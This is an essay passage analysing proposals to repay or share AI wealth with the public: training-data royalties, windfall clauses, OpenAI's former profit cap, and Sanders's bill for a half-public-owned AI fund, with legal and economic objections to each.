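| Collective bargaining | Members of the group | The group's bargaining power | Yes, if enough members hold out together |

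### Would the payments be too small to matter?

A 5 per cent levy on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion would raise $650 million. If a government divided this among contributors by the length of their work, and OpenAI's training data were as large as the 20 trillion tokens assumed for Anthropic, the 70,000-word novel would earn $3.25 for the year and the 100-word Reddit comment less than half a cent. If the government divided the money equally among American residents instead, each would get about $2.

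A small payment isn't unfair if the debt is small, but spending a dollar to send someone half a cent is wasteful. A scheme could set a minimum payment and put smaller amounts into a common fund like Goodin's general pool. Sharing the money by length is also crude. India's plan would first divide it between kinds of work, so books and comments wouldn't share one pool split by word count. Deciding how much books as a class deserve would still be hard, though easier than deciding for a single novel.

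Apart from the money, paying professional authors might also be worth the trouble because a novelist could learn from a royalty statement that a developer used her book, which she often can't find out now. But a scheme that pays by category, as India's would, need not give her that information, because developers would only have to describe the kinds of data they used.

### Would the money go to publishers?

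BananaIP expects India's royalties to go mostly to publishers, film producers and record companies, because they own most of the valuable copyrights. It also distrusts the copyright societies that would hand out the money, citing allegations of mismanagement and the influence of those companies. Authors in a field without a working society might get nothing. Voluntary deals give some support to these fears, since the people who wrote Reddit's posts received none of the money Google paid for them.

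Legislators could give the right to payment to authors instead, and forbid them to sign it away. India did something similar in 2012, when it gave writers and composers a right to royalties from films and recordings that used their work. A 2022 Belgian law lets authors and performers collect money from streaming services and video-sharing platforms through collecting societies, even after transferring their other rights to a producer. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify and Sony Music are among the companies challenging it.

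On 19 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, concluded that EU law allows such a right in principle, though he objected to some of the details. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) adds two conditions. Authors must still be able to permit a use for free, and press publishers, who have a separate right under the law, must be able to refuse. The judges don't have to follow his opinion, and the case isn't about AI training. But if they agree with him, European countries could find it easier to design an AI royalty that publishers can't take, though they could find it harder to stop anyone from refusing it.

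If authors can permit a use for free, a powerful publisher could demand that permission as a condition of publishing a book, and many new authors would have to accept. The law would need to limit such demands to protect the authors with the least bargaining power.

### Would fees shut out small developers?

Perault worries that start-ups can't afford to clear the rights to everything they need. The objection is strongest against the learnright, since a company with ten employees can't negotiate with thousands of publishers. In the ANI case, Justice Bansal similarly thought that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources.

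His point is a stronger objection to requiring many separate licences than to requiring payment. Under India's plan, a start-up would need only one licence and would owe royalties only after it launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, says the working paper has two aims, to pay creators and to help start-ups compete. A large developer can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for News Corp's archive, but a small one can't. A royalty based on revenue would give both access to the same published work, at a price that grows with their sales.

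Any fee would still raise a start-up's costs, but if small companies were exempt, a large company could leave the training to one of them and then buy or distil the finished model. Schneier and Raghavan's plan closes most of this loophole, because a large company would pay for the words it generated even if someone else had trained the model on public data. Distillation could still cause disputes, since the company might argue that its model was trained only on another model's answers. The law would have to treat those answers as derived from public data, perhaps through a presumption like the one Mukherjee and Chang propose.

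## Would windfall clauses or public shareholdings repay the public?

A *windfall clause* is a developer's promise to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Until then it raises nothing, whereas a royalty on revenue raises money as soon as a developer starts selling. A government could also take shares in AI companies without waiting for a promise, as Sanders proposed in June 2026. Money from a windfall clause or public shareholdings would go to the public in general, not to the people whose work developers used.

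### How a windfall clause would work

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed the idea at Oxford University in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) and expanded it in a longer report the next year. They measure a developer's profits against annual world output, so the threshold rises as the global economy grows. As with income tax bands, each higher rate applies only to the profits within its band. In their example, a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

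| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in this band | Share given away | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The developer would give away just under 10 per cent of its profit.

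World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a developer would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $120 billion. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating profit would be $3.9 billion a year, about a thirtieth of that. A developer that earned $200 billion would owe 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the threshold, or $800 million, which is little more than half of what Anthropic paid to settle the claims over pirated books.

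The total also depends on how many companies share the market. If five developers earned $1 trillion each in 2060, instead of one earning $5 trillion, they would owe about $37 billion in total instead of $488 billion. The smaller total makes sense if the aim is to stop a single company from becoming overwhelmingly rich, but not as payment for training data, because five developers would have used at least as much of people's work as one.

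### Why would a developer sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money from a windfall clause to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and keep society stable. They also hoped that companies signing the clause would strengthen the expectation that AI be developed for everyone's good. Repaying contributors isn't among these four aims.

A developer might sign to improve its reputation, or because people who share in the gains are less likely to demand drastic political measures. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the expected cost of signing is low. In their example, a developer in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of reaching $5 trillion in profits by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year. Because money that far in the future is worth much less today, they discount it by 10 per cent a year and put the expected cost at about $650 million. (The standard formula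 gives about $1 billion on these assumptions.) For comparison, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $446.7 million in cash, or about $414 million in the 2010 dollars they use for their estimate.

They use the same reasoning to argue that signing is legal. American company law lets directors give money away if they reasonably think it benefits the company, and judges look at what the directors knew when they decided. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Facebook had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, so $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay, but the options were worth far less when granted.

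The argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion in November 2026, so they must see a fair chance of enormous profits, and a developer that signed a windfall clause today would be giving up something valuable. No leading developer has announced signing one.

Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could avoid paying through contractual loopholes or clever accounting, though they think careful drafting would prevent some of this. The accounting problem is serious because a developer can turn a profit into a loss by buying more computing, as Anthropic's accounts show. Somebody outside the company would also need the right to sue. American courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so a developer would probably have to sign a contract with a charity or government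 that gave the developer something in return and could inspect its books.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better overall, but they see two advantages in a windfall clause. It requires the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and its money can go to people in other countries. It could pay the Kenyan workers who labelled text for ChatGPT, for example, while the money from an American tax would almost certainly go to Americans.

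### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits is the closest any leading developer has come to a windfall clause. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limit would go to the charity.

OpenAI abolished the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion at the time, or 26 per cent of the company. It also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has taken on new investors since then, so the foundation's percentage has probably fallen.

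The shares are worth something to the public even if OpenAI never earns a fortune, while the cap would have given the charity nearly everything if profits had become enormous. The cap existed for that case, and OpenAI gave it up once such profits had become more realistic. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the change and did not block it. A promise like this is worth much less than it seems at signing if the company can renegotiate it as it grows richer.

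The foundation announced that it would first spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from the risks of AI. Those may be excellent causes, but no contributor can claim any of the money or vote on how to spend it.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They will choose the recipients, so the pledge doesn't repay contributors either.

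### What the companies propose for everyone

AI companies have also proposed policies for governments. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) describes the American Equity Fund that Altman proposed in 2021. Companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, and every adult American would receive cash and shares from the fund. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings.

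By July the company was discussing a more definite proposal, and Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) reported that it might give the government 5 per cent of its shares. The talks were at an early stage, according to TechSpot, which put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. At that value the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $127 for each American resident. Under Altman's 2021 plan, OpenAI would have given up a stake of that size every two years.

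In an interview covered by Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman complained of inaccuracies in the reports about the 5 per cent stake. The Washington Sun later alleged that he had privately rejected the plan.

Anthropic has supported the idea of national funds with stakes in AI, but it stayed out of the discussions about giving shares to the government, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, prefers taxes. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. A company that supports such a tax on itself pays nothing until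 a legislature passes it.

### Sanders's bill

Sanders uses the language of restitution, and one of his lines supplied the title of Hale's *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (2026). On 18 June 2026 he introduced his bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Its opening findings accuse a few oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns, like Norway's or Alaska's oil funds. The bill would create one as follows:

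1. Any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year issues new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owns half of the company.
2. A company that does anything besides AI has 90 days to separate its AI business, so that the public owns half of that part only.
3. The shares go into a fund, and a commission of seven people votes them.
4. Each year Congress may spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value on direct payments to Americans and on health care, education, housing and the environment.

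A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

The commissioners would come from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They couldn't own shares in AI companies, or work for one for five years after leaving the commission. They would appoint representatives to each company's board, who could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most decisions that need a majority of shareholders, but it couldn't pass one if all the other owners opposed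 it.

The bill covers far more than developers, because it also counts data centres, chips, networking equipment and advanced robots as AI businesses. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's value from current share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion that summer, so half of each company would have supplied only about an eighth of the $7 trillion. Most of the rest would presumably have come from chip makers and the AI divisions of large technology companies.

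Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,045 for each of 335 million residents. Sanders's office promises payments of more than $1,000 on this basis. But the bill lets Congress decide each year how to use the money, and spending it all on cheques would leave none of it for housing or health care.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so Sanders expects companies to pay dividends. Every share in a company normally earns the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in their most recent full accounts. Munis (2026) reports in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that Sanders replied "We will see what happens" when reporters asked what would happen if such companies stayed unprofitable.

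Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill. Altman met him that month and agreed that the public should own part of AI companies, but not half. Sanders was unimpressed by smaller offers and told the Associated Press that people like Altman and Trump might be hoping to "buy off the public" (Newsday, 2026).

### Trump's and Byrne's plans

In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, though not specifically for AI. His government has since bought or negotiated stakes in many companies, including the chip maker Intel. In June 2026, as AI companies prepared to sell shares, he said that "pieces could be given to the American public". Supporters in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

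His officials disagreed about what to do with such a stake. Munis cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that a 2025 law created for children. Vice President JD Vance opposes annual cash payments because he thinks they make poor people subservient to rich ones. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vance favours "pre-distribution", which he compares to workers bargaining together for better wages. In an October interview with *Time*, Trump said only that he might take stakes in AI companies.

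In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has suggested a National AI Dividend Fund. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes that the state help AI companies get scarce resources, such as public money, data and electricity, in return for a share of the resulting gains. For example, he says Microsoft has been offered power grid connection dates as late as 2033, and a company might give up a lot to be connected sooner.

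Unlike a tax, Byrne's plan would give the state part of a company in exchange for something the company needed, much as an investor gets a share, so nobody would have to settle whether developers had wronged anyone. But the plan would earn nothing from companies that didn't need the state's help.

| Plan | What companies would give up | Who would benefit | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A rising share of extremely large profits | Humanity broadly, especially people whom AI harms | No leading developer has announced that it has signed |
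| Altman's fund of 2021 | Shares worth 2.5% of their value each year | American adults | A proposal in an essay |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of its shares, once | The US government and, through it, the public | Altman disputed parts of the reports in July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each company, and half of later share issues | People in the United States | Introduced in June 2026, not passed |
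| Trump's stakes | Undecided | Undecided | Trump said in October 2026 that he might |
| Byrne's fund | A share of gains that the state helped to create | The British public | One MP's suggestion in August 2026 |

### What the public thinks

Sanders's idea is popular. The research firm Verasight found in June 2026 that nearly seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund. Diamant reports that support was still 64 per cent among people told that Sanders backed it. People readily favour a transfer that somebody else seems to be paying for, and many respondents may not have considered that their own pension funds hold some of the shares. The result also doesn't show whether people thought of the money as repayment or just wanted a share.

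The British public is similarly suspicious about who will gain. In a King's College London poll from May 2026, which Byrne cites, 65 per cent expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly.

### Is it legal to take half a company?

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, such as a tax on land, among the states by population. Sanders's bill avoids this by calling the charge an excise, a tax on an activity. But a court might decide that a tax measured by shares, and payable only in shares, is really a tax on property.

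The Constitution also forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation to raisin growers it had ordered to hand over part of their crop. Sanders's lawyers could answer that the raisin scheme wasn't a tax and courts have rarely treated a tax as a taking. Congress could improve its chances in court by charging a tax in money and letting companies choose to pay in shares, though a company might then borrow the money instead of giving up shares.

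Sanders's commission also has a legal weakness. The bill lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to such limits. If judges struck this one down and left the rest of the law in place, the president could replace commissioners at will and would effectively control half the votes in every large American AI company. That power could pass to a president whom the commission's supporters had voted against.

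### Can the government own the companies it regulates?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks they would not. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, he says the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, so it can't stay neutral if it also owns shares in them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) illustrates the temptation to favour them. A 2 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and the government would gain whenever the company grew.

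Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that some companies like the idea of a fund because a government that depends on their share prices may go easy on regulation and protect them from foreign competitors. If it did, Americans might receive a dividend from the fund but pay for it through higher AI prices.

Governments already have an interest in companies' success, because they tax profits. Sanders can also reply that his commission would be instructed to put safety and workers ahead of profit, and would have to publish its votes every three months. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about the commission, but not about the members of Congress who would have promised voters an annual cheque. A small stake with no votes would tempt them less to put profit first than owning half the industry would.

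DeHaven also denies that AI resembles oil. Norway and Alaska built their funds with money from resources the state already owned or controlled, whereas Congress would be taking shares in private companies. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource because it comes from humanity's collective knowledge. His reply depends on the social inheritance argument, which supports sharing AI wealth but doesn't show that the government owns individual works such as novels.

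Another difference is that Norway's fund invests in thousands of companies around the world, partly to make the country less dependent on oil, while Sanders's fund would hold shares in a single industry. If that industry crashed, the payments would shrink just as some of the people receiving them were losing their jobs.

### Would investment and share prices fall?

The Center Square, a news service, reports that some critics expected Sanders's plan to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat many companies that moved their headquarters abroad as American, but it couldn't stop investors from backing a new company in Canada or Singapore.

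The rule about later share issues may do more harm than the original tax. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion. Under the rule, the fund still owns half, so its holding rises from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's share sale in November, which raised about $81 billion, would have cost its earlier private owners more than $40 billion. Companies that need vast sums for computing would borrow more or build less. People who want AI development to slow down may see that as an advantage, but it would reduce the wealth available to share.

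Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also objects that the $7 trillion estimate uses today's share prices, which would fall if the government took half of each company and announced that it might slow the business down. Cameron adds that technology companies pay very small dividends, so a 5 per cent payout would be about ten times what their shareholders usually get. The fund would have to sell shares to pay people, and would lose votes each time it sold. In Cameron's view, the government could not keep using its shares both to regulate the companies and to pay the public.

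This goes too far, because any large shareholder can vote and collect dividends, as Norway's fund does. A profitable company could also pay higher dividends if half its owners insisted. But the conflict is real while companies need their cash for computing, which is also when voters would be waiting for their first $1,000.

Sanders says the public can't lose, because it would get the shares without buying them. The Treasury wouldn't lose money it had spent, but a family that relied on the payments would be worse off if they halved, and lower share prices would also reduce capital gains tax revenue.

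### Repayment or tax?

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit-sharing as compensation that acknowledges the human work behind AI. But restitution has to go to the people at whose expense somebody gained. Under a windfall clause, the developer decides whether to promise anything, the people distributing the money decide who needs it, and nothing is due until profits are immense. If the person who took your van promised to give a tenth of any future fortune to charity, you would still want your £80. O'Keefe and colleagues rightly call the payment a donation.

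Sanders's bill is compulsory, so it looks more like collecting a debt, but it would collect from some of the wrong people. A chip maker that sold its products at the usual price would give up half its AI business. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November at the full price of $83 would lose as much per share as an early investor whose money had multiplied many times. Under the beneficiary principle, the recent buyer would owe nothing.

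As with Schneier and Raghavan's AI Dividend, the payments would go to Americans whether or not they had contributed anything, and contributors abroad would get nothing. The size of the stake also isn't based on what contributors supplied. If the contributors of all the training data together deserved 20 per cent of a developer's value, the proportion that the playwrights won from MGM, a 5 per cent stake would cover a quarter of the debt. A 50 per cent stake would exceed the debt by 30 percentage points, and Sanders would need another reason to take the rest.

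His other reasons are that Americans may deserve a share of wealth that rests on inherited knowledge, may need an income if AI destroys their jobs, and may want a say in decisions that affect them. The last reason has little to do with money. In the Verasight poll, 81 per cent wanted the government to be able to block AI systems it considers too risky, which an ordinary law could allow. All three are reasons for a tax or regulation, and they would hold even if judges ruled that every developer had trained its models lawfully. The accusation of theft makes the bill easier to attack, because if developers did steal, the shares should go first to the people they stole from.

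An equal payment could still roughly settle some debts. A national fund could serve as Goodin's general pool for Americans whom nobody can trace, such as most people who wrote old forum posts. It wouldn't replace individual compensation for contributors who can prove a claim, and the bill doesn't cancel their right to sue.

Public shareholdings would, however, give the government a financial stake in the outcome of contributors' claims. If the public owned half of a developer and authors won $10 billion from it, the public would bear about $5 billion of the cost. Congress, which writes copyright law, would have a reason to keep such claims small. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring each company to set aside money for contributors' claims before the public fund takes its shares.
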